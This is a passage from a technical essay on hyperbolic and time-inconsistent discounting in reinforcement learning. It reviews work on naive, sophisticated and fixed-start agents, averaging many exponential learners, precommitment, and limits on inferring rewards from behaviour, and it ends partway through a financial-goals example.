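Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, used these differences to infer preferences from behaviour. Their agents walk across a grid to find lunch. The options include a vegetarian cafe and two branches of a donut store. Branch D1 is slightly closer to the starting point, and branch D2 is on the shortest path to the cafe.

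Alice is naive. She values the cafe more overall, so she sets off along the shortest path to it, but when she gets close to D2 the donuts are only moments away and she stops there. Her route makes little sense for someone with a stable preference, who would have gone to D1 for donuts or kept walking to the cafe. Beth has similar preferences but is sophisticated. She predicts that she would give in at D2, so she takes a longer route around it. Without that route, she would go straight to D1, or walk past D2 if she valued the cafe enough to resist.

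In the formal model, Alice and Beth differ in one number. The value of taking action a in state s, when the agent imagines doing so after a delay of j steps, is

EU(s, a, j) = U(s, a)/(1 + kj) + E[EU(s′, a′, j + 1)],

where U is the immediate utility, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the agent expects to take there. The naive agent predicts a′ as if it will still be judging from today, with delay j + 1. The sophisticated agent predicts a′ with delay 0, which is how it will actually judge when it gets there. Both agents choose with some noise, taking each action with probability proportional to e^(α × EU), so a higher α means fewer mistakes.

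Evans and colleagues then used the model to infer an agent's preferences, beliefs and biases from its behavior. They put a prior on k, α, the utilities of the restaurants, the agent's beliefs about which were open, and whether the agent was naive, sophisticated or didn't discount. They then computed a posterior from the observed routes. Assuming that Alice had full knowledge of the restaurants, they inferred from her route that she was either very noisy or naive. If she was naive, she had to value the cafe more than the donuts, but not by enough to resist them.

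The model also received three episodes in which an agent chose the donut store twice and the cafe once, taking Beth's detour to the cafe. It assigned a probability of 0.59 to the agent preferring the cafe. A model that did not allow for time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and could explain the detour only as noise.

The researchers compared these inferences with those of people. When 50 people saw the three episodes, 54% (±7 points) said that the agent preferred the cafe. In another experiment, 120 people first saw evidence that the agent liked the cafe, and then gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. In a third experiment, people who had no such background and didn't know whether the agent's beliefs were accurate more often explained the routes by a preference for one branch over the other or by false beliefs, such as Alice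 not knowing that D1 was open. The model also ranked these explanations above time inconsistency, because temptation explains the routes only for a narrow range of utilities.

I think these results show that such inferences are possible, but not that they are reliable. The 54% figure is barely distinguishable from an even split, and matching people's guesses isn't the same as recovering a known preference. An agent's route does carry information about whether it is naive or sophisticated, but an observer first has to rule out the agent's ignorance as an explanation.

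### A game among successive selves

Sophisticated choice is easy to compute by backward induction when a run has a last step. The agent works out what it will do at the last step, then uses that to work out what it will do at the step before, and so on back to the present. The gym example needs only two rounds of this. Backward induction has no starting point if the run has no last step.

Lattimore and Hutter handle this case by treating the agent as a series of players, one for each time step. Each player chooses a single action to maximize reward as discounted from its own step. A policy is a subgame perfect equilibrium if, after every history, no player can do better by changing its own action while the others follow the policy. Skalse and Abate define a sophisticated policy by the same condition.

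Lattimore and Hutter prove that at least one such equilibrium exists if there are finitely many actions and observations, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the expected discounted value still to come shrinks to zero over time, whatever the agent does. Exponential discounting always meets the last condition. Hyperbolic discounting doesn't always meet it, because the sum of 1/(1 + kt) over all t is infinite, so the rewards themselves have to fade. The proof cuts off all rewards after some step, which gives a finite game that backward induction can solve. As the cutoff moves later, some sequence of these solutions converges to a policy that is an equilibrium of the original game.

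There can be more than one equilibrium, though, with different values. The previous section's agent is naive: it looks only one step ahead and keeps postponing a reward that grows from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4. A sophisticated agent with the same discounting has exactly two equilibria. In one, it would collect at any odd-numbered step, so it gets 1/2 at step 1. In the other, it would collect at any even-numbered step, so it gets 2/3 at step 2. Both are stable because the agent waits at a given step if it would collect at the next one, and collects otherwise.

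Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the first player should choose the second equilibrium, since it moves first and prefers 2/3. But by the same reasoning, the player at step 2 should choose the first equilibrium, which would now bring 3/4 at step 3. An agent that picked its favourite equilibrium afresh at every step would go back to postponing forever. So a sophisticated agent here also has to stick to one equilibrium. Lattimore and Hutter count this problem as another reason to use consistent discounting.

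Ties can produce several equilibria even in short episodic problems. In one of Skalse and Abate's examples, an agent facing a choice between a reward of 1 immediately and a reward of 2 one step later is indifferent. One step before the choice, it prefers the later reward, because the two options are then worth 1/2 and 2/3. The value of heading towards the choice therefore depends on how the agent will break the tie. To get a single answer, Skalse and Abate assume that it chooses among equally good actions with equal probability. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) cites a result by Krusell and Smith that a standard economic growth model with quasi-hyperbolic discounting has a continuum of equilibria.

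Some long-running problems have the opposite difficulty, in that no simple rule is an equilibrium. Skalse and Abate describe a junction where an agent with discount function d(t) = 1/(1 + t) can either take a reward of 1, with a 99% chance of being back at the junction two steps later, or leave and receive 100 after 29 steps, which is worth 3.33. If the agent expects to take the small reward every time, staying is worth only 3.01, so it should leave. If it expects to leave next time, taking the small reward once more and then leaving is worth about 4.1, so it should stay. A stationary sophisticated policy therefore has to randomize.

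### Learning an equilibrium

Many reinforcement learning methods build on policy iteration, which estimates the value of the current policy, switches to the action with the highest estimated value in each state, and repeats. With exponential discounting, each round leaves the policy at least as good as before in every state. With other discount functions, this guarantee fails because a change that benefits the agent's later self can leave its earlier self worse off. Huang, Yu and Zhang (2026) also point out, in *Policy Iteration Achieves Regularized Equilibrium under Time Inconsistency*, that the equilibrium the algorithm is meant to reach is not known in advance and might not exist.

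In *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems*, Lesmana and Pun (2021) update the policy backwards from the last step, for problems that have one, and prove that this reaches an equilibrium. They argue that an agent without a commitment device should use an equilibrium policy, for example if it acts on a person's behalf and has to keep its plans open to revision. The case for an equilibrium policy seems weaker when a designer can give the agent a clock and a fixed starting point, unless the person whose preferences it serves would also change their mind.

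An agent may also become sophisticated by watching itself. *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* (Hu and Zhou, 2024) studies a naive agent that decides when to stop a random process lasting T periods. After each round, the agent sees what it actually did at every point, assumes that its later selves will do the same, and replans. It becomes fully sophisticated after at most T − 1 rounds, because each round corrects at least one more step, working back from the end. In the gym example, one round is enough, because an agent that has seen itself skip the exercise won't buy the membership again.

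Three papers from 2026 extend these methods to harder problems. Huang and colleagues work in continuous time with a fixed end date and add a bonus for randomness in the agent's actions. They prove that policy iteration then converges exponentially fast to an equilibrium if actions affect the average direction in which the state moves but not how much it fluctuates.

Guo, Huang and Yu (2026), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems*, present an algorithm that doesn't require the agent to know how its environment works. The algorithm holds fixed its current estimates of how future selves will behave and improves the policy as in an ordinary problem, then updates those estimates to match the new policy and repeats. On a portfolio-tracking task with non-exponential discounting, the learned policy came close to the theoretical equilibrium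 but varied noticeably more between training runs than a policy learned under exponential discounting.

Cao and Wang (2026), in *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization*, prove that policy iteration converges in problems with no end date if the agent discounts steeply enough, and give an example where it fails when the discounting is not steep enough. In the example, an agent loses 2 at every step it spends in a bad state, and can leave for good by losing an extra 4. Its discount function is ½ × 0.99^t + ½ × 0.01^t, which is almost the same as quasi-hyperbolic discounting with β = 0.5 and δ = 0.99.

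This agent procrastinates. Leaving now gives a loss of 6, while leaving at the next step gives a loss of 2 + 6/2 = 5, so the agent stays if it expects to leave at the next step. If it expects to stay almost indefinitely, the future losses are so large that it leaves at once. Policy iteration therefore alternates between a policy that nearly always leaves and one that nearly always stays. In the only equilibrium, the agent leaves with probability slightly under one half at each step, but the algorithm never converges to it. An agent trained this way could look patient or impatient depending on when training stopped.

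### What behaviour can't reveal about rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Skalse and Abate ask how much an observer could learn in the best case. They assume an episodic environment with finitely many states and actions. The observer has unlimited data and knows how the environment works, the discount function, whether the agent is naive or sophisticated, and how noisy its choices are. As in the gridworld, the agent takes each action with probability proportional to e^(α × Q), where Q is the action's value as the agent judges it.

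Adding the same number to the value of every action in a state leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the observer can't determine that number. Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions produce the same behaviour if and only if their action values differ, in each state, by an amount that doesn't depend on the action.

This ambiguity doesn't affect predictions about the same agent in the same environment, but it matters if the observer wants to use the inferred rewards with another discount function, for example to work out what a present-biased person would want if they were consistent. Suppose an agent with d(t) = 1/(1 + t) chooses between a reward now and a reward one step later, and the observer doesn't know how large the rewards are.

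| Possible rewards | Values to the hyperbolic agent | Difference | Values with γ = 0.9 | Best choice with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 now or 11 later | 10 and 5.5 | 4.5 | 10 and 9.9 | take it now |
| 20 now or 31 later | 20 and 15.5 | 4.5 | 20 and 27.9 | wait |

The hyperbolic agent behaves the same way in both cases, so the observer cannot determine which is true from any amount of data about this choice. But the consistent agent should take the early reward in one case and wait in the other.

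Skalse and Abate show that this happens in nearly every episodic environment. It happens whenever the agent's actions affect the chance of reaching some state before the end and the two discount functions give different weights to a reward one step away. For any reward function, there is then another that produces the same behaviour but has different optimal policies under the exponential function. The result also covers resolute agents. The mismatch between the discount functions causes the problem, rather than hyperbolic discounting itself, so an observer who watched an exponential agent with γ = 0.8 and wanted the best policy for γ = 0.9 would face it too.

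Evans and colleagues could still draw conclusions about Alice and Beth because they assumed much more about the rewards. Each restaurant had just two utilities, one on arrival and one a step later, which fell within a limited range and stayed the same across episodes. Assumptions like these can rule out many alternative reward functions, but they have to come from outside the observed behaviour.

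## Building hyperbolic values from exponential ones

Most of the agents in the previous section know how their environment works, so they can predict when each reward will arrive and weight it by any d(t). A reinforcement learning agent usually has to learn its values from experience, and the standard method assumes exponential discounting. Researchers have got around this by having an agent learn many exponentially discounted values at once and average them.

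### Why one-step learning needs a constant rate

Temporal-difference learning updates the value of a state each time the agent leaves it. If the agent moves from state s to state s′ and receives a reward r, it changes its estimate V(s) by

α × [r + γV(s′) − V(s)],

where α is a small learning rate. The expression in brackets is called the prediction error. The agent doesn't have to wait and see which rewards eventually follow s, because V(s′) already summarizes them.

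A single γ works here because the discount rate is constant. With hyperbolic discounting, the proportion of value lost per step depends on how far away the reward is, and V(s′) doesn't include that distance. If k = 1 per step, a V(s′) of 10 could come from a reward of 20 one step away or a reward of 110 ten steps away. From s, one step earlier, the first is worth 20/3, or about 6.67, and the second is worth 110/12, or about 9.17. No rule that uses only V(s′) can give both answers. *General non-linear Bellman equations* (2019) notes that the usual recursive formula limits an agent to exponential discounting.

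Applying the hyperbolic formula at each step makes an agent discount exponentially, because it replaces γ with a constant, 1/(1 + k). With k = 1, a reward ten steps away would keep 1/1,024 of its value instead of 1/11. Kurth-Nelson and Redish showed in simulation that the agent's apparent time preference depended on how the designer divided up the wait. When they represented a ten-step wait as one long state, a learner using the formula discounted hyperbolically. When they split the same wait into ten short states, it discounted exponentially with γ = 1/2.

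### Averaging exponential curves

The way around this starts from a simple integral:

∫₀¹ γ^(kt) dγ = [γ^(kt+1)/(kt + 1)]₀¹ = 1/(1 + kt).

With k = 1, the left side is the average of γ^t over all values of γ between 0 and 1. It equals 1 at t = 0, 1/2 at t = 1 and 1/3 at t = 2. The average falls quickly at first because the exponentials with small γ lose most of their value immediately, then flattens because only those with γ close to 1 still contribute much.

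Fedus and colleagues apply the identity to the value of an action. Write Q^γ(s, a) for the value of taking action a in state s and then following a policy π, with exponential discount factor γ. The hyperbolic value under the same policy is

Q_hyp(s, a) = E[Σ r_t/(1 + kt)]

= E[Σ r_t ∫₀¹ γ^(kt) dγ]

= ∫₀¹ E[Σ (γ^k)^t r_t] dγ

= ∫₀¹ Q^(γ^k)(s, a) dγ.

The second line substitutes the identity, and the third swaps the sum and the integral, which is allowed if the discounted sums are finite. Every value in the last line is exponentially discounted, with discount factor γ^k, so temporal-difference learning can estimate it. Fedus and colleagues consider only runs that end, since hyperbolic values can otherwise be infinite.

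All of these values must be for the same policy. If each learner's value were computed as if the action it rates highest would be taken at every later step, the average would combine futures that can't all happen.

The same method works for any discount function that is a weighted average of exponentials, d(t) = ∫₀¹ w(γ)γ^t dγ. For the hyperbola, w(γ) = (1/k)γ^(1/k−1), which is the earlier belief about an unknown hazard rate λ, rewritten with γ = e^(−λ). Quasi-hyperbolic discounting needs only two learners, one with γ = δ and weight β, and one with γ = 0 and weight 1 − β. The second learner counts only immediate rewards.

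### The error at long delays

A real agent can learn only finitely many values, so Fedus and colleagues replace the integral with a sum over a list of discount factors:

Q_hyp(s, a) ≈ Σ (γ_(i+1) − γ_i) × w(γ_i) × Q^(γ_i)(s, a).

The approximation is good at short delays and poor at long ones. The table shows this for k = 1 per step, with equally weighted learners whose discount factors are evenly spaced between 0 and 1. For example, nine learners have γ = 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9.

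| Delay in steps | Exact hyperbola | 9 learners | 99 learners | 999 learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5000 | 0.5000 | 0.5000 | 0.5000 |
| 10 | 0.0909 | 0.0546 | 0.0869 | 0.0905 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.000003 | 0.0058 | 0.0094 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | practically 0 | 0.0000004 | 0.0006 |

At a long enough delay, only the most patient learner still contributes, so the average falls exponentially at that learner's rate. Fedus and colleagues therefore place more of their discount factors near 1. But learning can become unstable if γ is too close to 1, so they also set a maximum, γ_max. Cutting off the integral there multiplies the hyperbola by γ_max^(t+1/k). (Their appendix gives the factor as γ_max^(kt), but integrating their weights up to γ_max gives the exponent above.) The γ_max^t part of this factor changes the agent's choices. With γ_max = 0.99, the value of a reward 100 steps away, relative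 to an immediate one, is only 37% of what it would be under the true hyperbola.

### Voting among small learners

Kurth-Nelson and Redish built an agent of this kind in 2009 as a model of animal learning. It consists of many small learners, each with its own γ drawn evenly from between 0 and 1, its own value for every state and its own prediction error. Only the agent as a whole can act. It adds up the values that the learners give to each available action, and picks an action with probability proportional to its total. A learner that puts almost no value on any of the options therefore has almost no influence on the choice. (The agent also explores at random, less and less often as it collects rewards.)

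The researchers gave this agent Mazur's adjusting-delay test, in which two simulated levers led to rewards of different sizes. As with pigeons and rats, the slope of one delay plotted against the other depended on the ratio of the rewards, although every learner inside the agent discounted exponentially.

They then compared four designs on the ten-step wait, represented either as one long state or as ten short ones.

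| Design | One long state | Ten short states |
|---|---|---|
| One exponential learner | exponential | exponential |
| One hyperbolic learner | hyperbolic | exponential |
| Many exponential learners sharing one set of values | hyperbolic | exponential |
| Many exponential learners with separate values | hyperbolic | hyperbolic |

The third design fails because the learners average their values after every step. The average doesn't show whether a value of 10 came mostly from patient learners or from impatient ones, and the agent needs that information to discount the value correctly at the next step. So the agent must keep the values separate and average them only when it chooses an action.

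With 200 learners, the agent's discounting fitted a hyperbola almost perfectly. Including more patient learners made the curve shallower, and more impatient ones made it steeper. Some mixtures, such as one with mostly very patient and very impatient learners, don't produce a hyperbola.

There is some evidence that discount rates also vary within the brain. Masset et al. (2023), in *Multi-Timescale Reinforcement Learning in the Brain*, found that dopamine neurons in mice encode prediction errors with different discount rates, and that a neuron's rate in one task was correlated with its rate in another. This fits the model, but doesn't show that the brain averages the values as the model requires.

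### Removing a later option

The pigeons described earlier sometimes pecked a key that removed their own chance to take a smaller-sooner reward. In *A reinforcement learning model of precommitment in decision making*, Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2010) tested whether their agent would learn to do the same.

The agent first chooses between two paths, each starting with a wait of 100 steps. One then leads to a choice between a reward of 10 after one more step and a reward of 50 after 50 more steps. The other leads only to the reward of 50. With 1,000 learners and k = 1 per step, the agent preferred the smaller reward by 5.2 to 1 when it reached the choice between rewards. At the start, however, its preference was 2.3 to 1 for the path that leads only to the larger reward.

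The hyperbolic formula explains both results. At the free choice, the small reward is worth 10/2 = 5 and the large one 50/51 = 0.98. From the start, 100 steps earlier, they are worth 10/102 = 0.10 and 50/151 = 0.33. The agent has learned that it usually takes the small reward when free to choose, so the value it assigns to the free choice is mostly that of the small reward. It therefore does better by committing to the large reward. By the same arithmetic, it would still commit if committing cut the large reward from 50 to 21.

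No single learner reverses its ranking. About 97% of the learners have a γ below about 0.968, so they prefer the small reward, and they all also prefer the path that leads to the free choice. But votes are weighted by value, and most learners put almost no value on anything more than 100 steps away. At the start, the most patient 3% account for over 95% of the value of both rewards, so they decide the vote.

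Kurth-Nelson and Redish also prove that an agent with only one value per state can't do this, as long as discounting two values over the same delay never changes their order. The value of the free choice is the average of the two rewards' values, weighted by how often the agent takes each. If the agent prefers the small reward, this average is higher than the value of the large reward alone. The 100-step wait then discounts both values without changing their order, so the agent still prefers the free choice.

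In the terms of the previous section, the agent is sophisticated, because its values at the start reflect what it will actually do later. It doesn't need a model of itself for this, because it learns from the consequences of its own choices. It would therefore have to experience the situation many times before it learned to commit.

The wait before the free choice has to be long enough for the ranking to change. With these rewards, the formula gives a minimum of 11.25 − 1/k steps, or about 10 when k = 1. In the simulations, longer waits made the agent more likely to commit, as Rachlin and Green had found with pigeons. Steeper discounting (a larger k) made commitment less likely when the wait was short but more likely when it was long, because a steep hyperbola has flattened out by then and the larger reward looks better.

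Commitment also depends heavily on the few most patient learners. In a test with k = 5, the agent committed with 1,000 learners but not with 100, although the two discount curves looked very similar. Raising the γ of the most patient of the 100 learners from 0.99 to 0.999 restored commitment. In *Don't Let Me Do That!* (2012), Kurth-Nelson and Redish also used discount curves measured in two people whose best-fitting k was about the same. They predicted that, if asked six days ahead, one would commit to waiting a day for $150 instead of taking $100, and the other would not. They didn't test these predictions, but the example suggests that a fitted k can be a poor guide to whether someone will commit.

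### A recursive alternative

Alexander and Brown proposed a way to discount hyperbolically with only one value per state. As Zarr, Alexander and Brown (2014) explain in *Discounting of reward sequences*, the rule is

V(s) = (r + V(s′))/(1 + kV(s′)/R̄),

where R̄ is the total reward that the agent expects on a trial. The ratio V(s′)/R̄ shows how far away the reward is. If there is a single reward of size R, d steps from s′, then R̄ = R and V(s′) = R/(1 + kd). Putting these into the rule gives V(s) = R/(1 + k(d + 1)), which is exactly the hyperbola. In the earlier example, where V(s′) = 10 could come from a reward of 20 or one of 110, R̄ supplies the missing information.

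The rule gives the wrong values when a trial has more than one reward. Suppose k = 1 and a reward of 10 is ten steps away, so its value should be 10/11, or 0.91. If the agent has already collected another 10 on the same trial, R̄ is 20, and the rule gives 1.67. Branching paths cause a similar problem, because R̄ is then an average that includes rewards the agent won't receive. In the precommitment task, an agent using the rule preferred the free choice whenever it preferred the small reward, as the proof implies.

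Zarr and colleagues reply that the rule does produce precommitment if R̄ is the reward remaining on the trial, although they mention this only as an unpublished simulation. The change would also fix the example above. But the agent then has to keep track of which rewards are still to come, and the rule was appealing largely because it avoided this.

They also tested how people value sequences of rewards. Twenty-five people made hypothetical choices between an immediate sum and three payments of $1,000 spaced one or five years apart. The recursive rule implies that payments in a sequence raise each other's value, while averaging exponential learners implies that people discount each payment separately. Hyperbolic discounting of each payment separately fitted significantly better than the recursive rule, which two of the researchers had proposed. But the answers were noisy, and plain exponential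 discounting was the best model for more people (seven) than any other.

*Hyperbolically-Discounted Reinforcement Learning on Reward-Punishment Framework* (Kobayashi, 2021) used the recursive rule to train neural networks. The rule needs positive values, so the agent learned rewards and punishments separately. Across 50 runs of each task, the agent did better than exponential discounting at balancing a pole on a cart, but worse than exponential discounting with γ = 0.99 at swinging up a two-link arm. Neither task involves a choice between a smaller-sooner and a larger-later reward, so the results don't show the agent's time preferences.

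### Pathworld

Fedus and colleagues brought the averaging method to deep reinforcement learning in 2019. Their agent uses one neural network to process the state, with a separate small output layer for each γ, and acts on the weighted sum of the outputs.

The first test of the method used Pathworld, a simple environment where the agent picks one of several paths and follows it to the end. Path i is i² steps long and has a reward of i at the end, so reward grows more slowly than length. The agent trained without risk, using hyperbolic discounting with k = 0.05 per step. At test time, each episode had a hidden, constant risk of death per step, drawn from the distribution that corresponds to this hyperbola. The true value of path i is therefore i/(1 + 0.05i²).

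The agent's estimates of the path values had a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with 0.566 for the best single γ. However, a wrong value can still lead to the right choice. The table compares the exact hyperbolic values with those for γ = 0.975, which Fedus and colleagues chose so that the exponential agent would pick the right path.

| Path | Length | Reward | True value | Value with γ = 0.975 |
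|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.81 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 2.22 | 2.67 |
| 5 | 25 | 5 | 2.22 | 2.66 |
| 7 | 49 | 7 | 2.03 | 2.02 |
| 9 | 81 | 9 | 1.78 | 1.16 |

The exponential agent picks path 4, which is as good as path 5, so it loses nothing. But if only paths 2 and 9 were open, it would take path 2 even though path 9 is worth more.

The hyperbolic agent's advantage also shrank when its assumptions were wrong. Its error was 0.493 with k set to 0.1, twice the true value, and 0.814 with k set to 0.025, half the true value. The second error is worse than that of the best single γ. When the researchers instead drew the risk from a uniform distribution with the same mean, the error was 0.235 for the hyperbolic agent and 0.266 for γ = 0.975.

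Pathworld shows that an agent can learn accurate hyperbolic values with ordinary temporal-difference methods if the designer supplies the right k, but not that agents develop hyperbolic preferences by themselves. It also can't show a dynamic reversal, because the agent makes one decision per episode and can't reconsider it. For the same reason, naive, sophisticated and resolute agents would behave identically there.

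### Atari games

Fedus and colleagues then added hyperbolic discounting to Rainbow, a strong agent for playing Atari video games. The new agent did better than Rainbow on 14 of 19 randomly chosen games, with three training runs per game.

To find out why, they trained another version that learned values for the same range of discount factors but chose actions using a single exponentially discounted value. It did about as well, with no significant difference. The improvement therefore seems to come from learning several values at once rather than from hyperbolic choice, probably because the extra values give the shared network more to learn from. Learning several values also helped an older agent, C51, on nine of ten games, but its effect on Rainbow varied a lot between games. Rainbow's average score rose from about 11,800 to 65,000 in *Seaquest* but fell from about 21,600 to 900 in *Private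 Eye*.

The hyperbolic agent's discounting may also not have been very hyperbolic. For their Atari agents, Fedus and colleagues list ten discount factors, a maximum γ of 0.99 and k = 0.01 per step. If the hyperbolic agent used these settings, its weight on a reward 500 steps away was at most 0.7% of its weight on an immediate one, because averaging discount factors up to 0.99 can't give later rewards more relative weight than 0.99 alone does. The true hyperbola gives 17%. The comparison is therefore little evidence of whether the long tail of a hyperbola would help in these games. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) raises a different objection, that the 2019 work overlooked the need for policies that depend on time.

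More recent work uses several discount factors without trying to produce hyperbolic discounting. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) lets the agent learn how much weight to give each discount factor in each state. The agent trained on three gridworld tasks in a row, and the last included a large reward that disappeared after a time limit. It learned to collect this reward in all ten runs, although in about half of them it gave most weight to discount factors that did worse when used alone. The weights are trained to predict total undiscounted reward, so the discount factors help the agent learn but don't give it a fixed preference for earlier rewards.

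## Whether trained hyperbolic agents reverse their choices

The hyperbolic agent that Fedus and colleagues built has a stationary policy, so its choices don't depend on how much time has passed. Two later papers argue that an agent like this can't reverse its preferences. Schultheis and colleagues say that because the agent's values and policy are static, it fails to "model preference reversals over time". *Decoupling Time and Risk* calls a stationary policy "structurally incapable" of the reversals that hyperbolic discounting implies.

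Both papers propose the same remedy, which is to let the agent's choices depend on the time and to weight each reward by its delay from the start of the run. This is the fixed-start agent described earlier, which Lattimore and Hutter proved never abandons a plan. It is strange to expect reversals from such an agent, and I think the disagreement is mostly about what "reversal" means.

### A corridor with a fork

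Suppose an agent walks along a corridor that forks after three steps. One branch leads to a reward of 5 at step 4, and the other to a reward of 10 at step 7. The agent discounts hyperbolically with k = 1 per step.

At the start, the 5 is worth 5/(1 + 4) = 1 and the 10 is worth 10/(1 + 7) = 1.25. At the fork, the 5 is one step away and the 10 is four steps away, so they are worth 5/2 = 2.5 and 10/5 = 2.

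A sliding agent, which measures delays from the present, therefore prefers the reward of 10 when it starts but takes the reward of 5 when it reaches the fork. This is a dynamic reversal. The agent doesn't need a clock to produce it, because its position in the corridor shows how far away the rewards are, and a stationary policy can assign different actions to different positions.

The fixed-start agent does not reverse its choice. At the fork, it still divides the reward of 5 by 5 and the reward of 10 by 8, which gives 1 and 1.25, so it takes the reward of 10.

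To test for a static reversal, we can offer each agent two separate choices at step 0, one with both rewards near and one with both rewards three steps further away. The table also includes a third choice, made at step 3, with the same delays as the near choice.

| Choice | Sliding agent | Fixed-start agent |
|---|---|---|
| At step 0: 5 after 1 step, or 10 after 4 | takes 5 (2.5 against 2) | takes 5 (2.5 against 2) |
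| At step 0: 5 after 4 steps, or 10 after 7 | takes 10 (1 against 1.25) | takes 10 (1 against 1.25) |
| At step 3: 5 after 1 more step, or 10 after 4 more | takes 5 (2.5 against 2) | takes 10 (1 against 1.25) |

Both agents show a static reversal in the first two rows. As in the earlier example with $1M and $1.1M, the sliding agent violates time consistency and the fixed-start agent violates time invariance. Time invariance would require the same choice in the first and third rows.

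This violation of time invariance seems to be what the two papers mean by a preference reversal. *Decoupling Time and Risk* points out that with k = 1, one more step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by 1/2 at step 0 and by 10/11 at step 9, with steps counted from the start of the run. An agent with these weights becomes more patient as the run goes on. A stationary policy can't reproduce this, because it must act the same way whenever it is in the same state. So the claim is right about time invariance but wrong about static reversals and about dynamic reversals, at least when the state shows how close the rewards are.

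*Decoupling Time and Risk* also objects that a stationary hyperbolic agent pursues an objective that resets at every step, so its behaviour may not be optimal for any single objective fixed at the start. That is true, but the resetting is what makes the agent reverse its choice at the fork.

### Would the agent commit itself?

In the plain corridor the agent has nothing to decide before the fork, so its early preference for the 10 never affects what it does. We can reveal the preference by adding a door at the start that opens onto a second corridor. This corridor has no fork and leads to the 10 at step 7. Going through the door is worth 1.25.

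The value of the open corridor depends on a detail in the training of the agent's many exponential learners. After a move to state s′, each learner updates towards a target that includes the value of a next action in s′, and the designer has to choose which action that is:

- Own best action: the target is r + γ × max Q^γ(s′, a′), where each learner picks the a′ that it rates highest itself. This is standard Q-learning.
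- Shared action: the target is r + γ × Q^γ(s′, a\*), where a\* is the action with the highest averaged value, which is what the agent as a whole would do.

From the start, a learner values the 5 at 5γ⁴ and the 10 at 10γ⁷. It prefers the 10 if γ³ is above 1/2, which means γ above about 0.794. If each learner assumes its own best action, the averaged value of the open corridor is

∫₀^0.794 5γ⁴ dγ + ∫_0.794^1 10γ⁷ dγ ≈ 0.315 + 1.053 = 1.368.

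The agent values the fork at more than either reward is worth on its own. The impatient learners' estimates assume it will take the 5 and the patient learners' estimates assume it will take the 10, although it can only collect one of them. The agent therefore ignores the door, walks to the fork and takes the 5. More experience won't correct the mistake, because no learner's target depends on what the agent does at the fork.

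This agent is naive in that it mispredicts its own later choice, but it is more optimistic than the naive agent Skalse and Abate define. Their agent would value the open corridor at 1.25, the value of its best plan, and would be indifferent to the door. The agent here would refuse the door even if the reward behind it were 10.9.

With the shared action, the agent is sophisticated, because every learner evaluates the walk to the 5, which is what the agent will do. The open corridor is then worth ∫₀¹ 5γ⁴ dγ = 1, and the agent goes through the door. It would do so for any reward above 8 behind the door.

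Fedus and colleagues don't make clear which rule they used. Their derivation defines all the exponential values under one policy, which implies a shared action. But they also say that the agent learns these values by standard Q-learning, in which each learner would use its own best action. They don't write out the target for the combined agent, and their appendix doesn't give the update. Their Pathworld results can't show which rule they used either, because both rules give the same values when there is only one decision.

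*Decoupling Time and Risk* does specify the rule for its own agent in pseudocode, where all learners use the same next action, selected using the combined values. The paper describes its stationary baseline as a variant of the same algorithm, so the baseline presumably follows the same rule. If so, the baseline should be sophisticated and would go through a door like this one when its discount weights favoured doing so.

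### An agent that grows more patient

Schultheis and colleagues derive their fixed-start agent from the earlier argument about an unknown hazard rate, but with a more general belief about that rate, a gamma distribution with parameters α₀ and β₀. The chance of surviving to time t is then

S(t) = 1/(1 + t/β₀)^α₀.

With α₀ = 1, this is the ordinary hyperbola with k = 1/β₀. The researchers use values of α₀ above 1, because otherwise a steady reward that could go on forever would have infinite value. The hazard the agent expects at time t is α₀/(β₀ + t).

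Their method works in continuous time and requires a known model of the environment. It finds the value V(x, t) of being in state x at time t from the equation

α(t) × V(x, t) = max over actions of [reward rate + expected rate of change of V],

where α(t) is the expected hazard. The left side is the rate at which the agent expects to lose value to the hazard. If it acts optimally, this equals the reward it is collecting plus the expected growth in the value of its position. A neural network takes in the state and the time and outputs V. Training samples random states and times, measures the difference between the two sides of the equation, and adjusts the network to shrink the squared difference. The agent doesn't have to learn by trial and error.

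In one of two simulations, an agent with a steady income can spend it for immediate reward or add it to a bank account, where the balance earns further reward as interest. The interest rate fluctuates, and the account has a maximum balance. At first the agent spends, because the run might end soon. After surviving for a while, it expects a lower risk of the run ending soon and starts to invest.

The other simulation is closer to the standard choice between smaller-sooner and larger-later rewards. An agent moves a point along a line, with a small reward nearby on the right and a large one further away on the left. Movement is penalized and slightly random. In the example run, the agent moves right and collects the small reward for some time, then crosses to the large one. The researchers also solved both tasks with exponential discounting, and the values and preferred action in each state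 then stayed constant over time.

These simulations show that a fixed-start hyperbolic agent can choose differently in the same state at different times, and that an exponential agent doesn't. But the change is the opposite of the reversals Ainslie and Strotz wanted to explain, in which someone typically plans to save and then spends. This agent spends first and saves later. It is also resolute. It follows the policy that was best at the start, which already includes the switch, so it would give up nothing to prevent its own later choice.

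Schultheis and colleagues also tried to recover the discount function from behaviour. When an agent switches actions, the two actions must have equal value, so the researchers looked for the α₀ and β₀ that made the values as close as possible at the observed switches. On simulated data with some noise in the switching times, the error was low near the true parameters. The method is useful if one already knows that the agent discounts from a fixed start. A sliding agent that switched because a reward had come close would violate this assumption, and the estimates could be badly wrong.

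### Two financial goals

*Decoupling Time and Risk* reports preference reversals in a savings task. The agent starts with wealth of 100 and chooses among 15 investment portfolios in each period. Halfway through the run it can pay 100 to meet an early goal, and at the end it can pay 150 to meet a late one. In the main comparison, the early goal gives a reward of 1,000 and the late goal gives 2,000.

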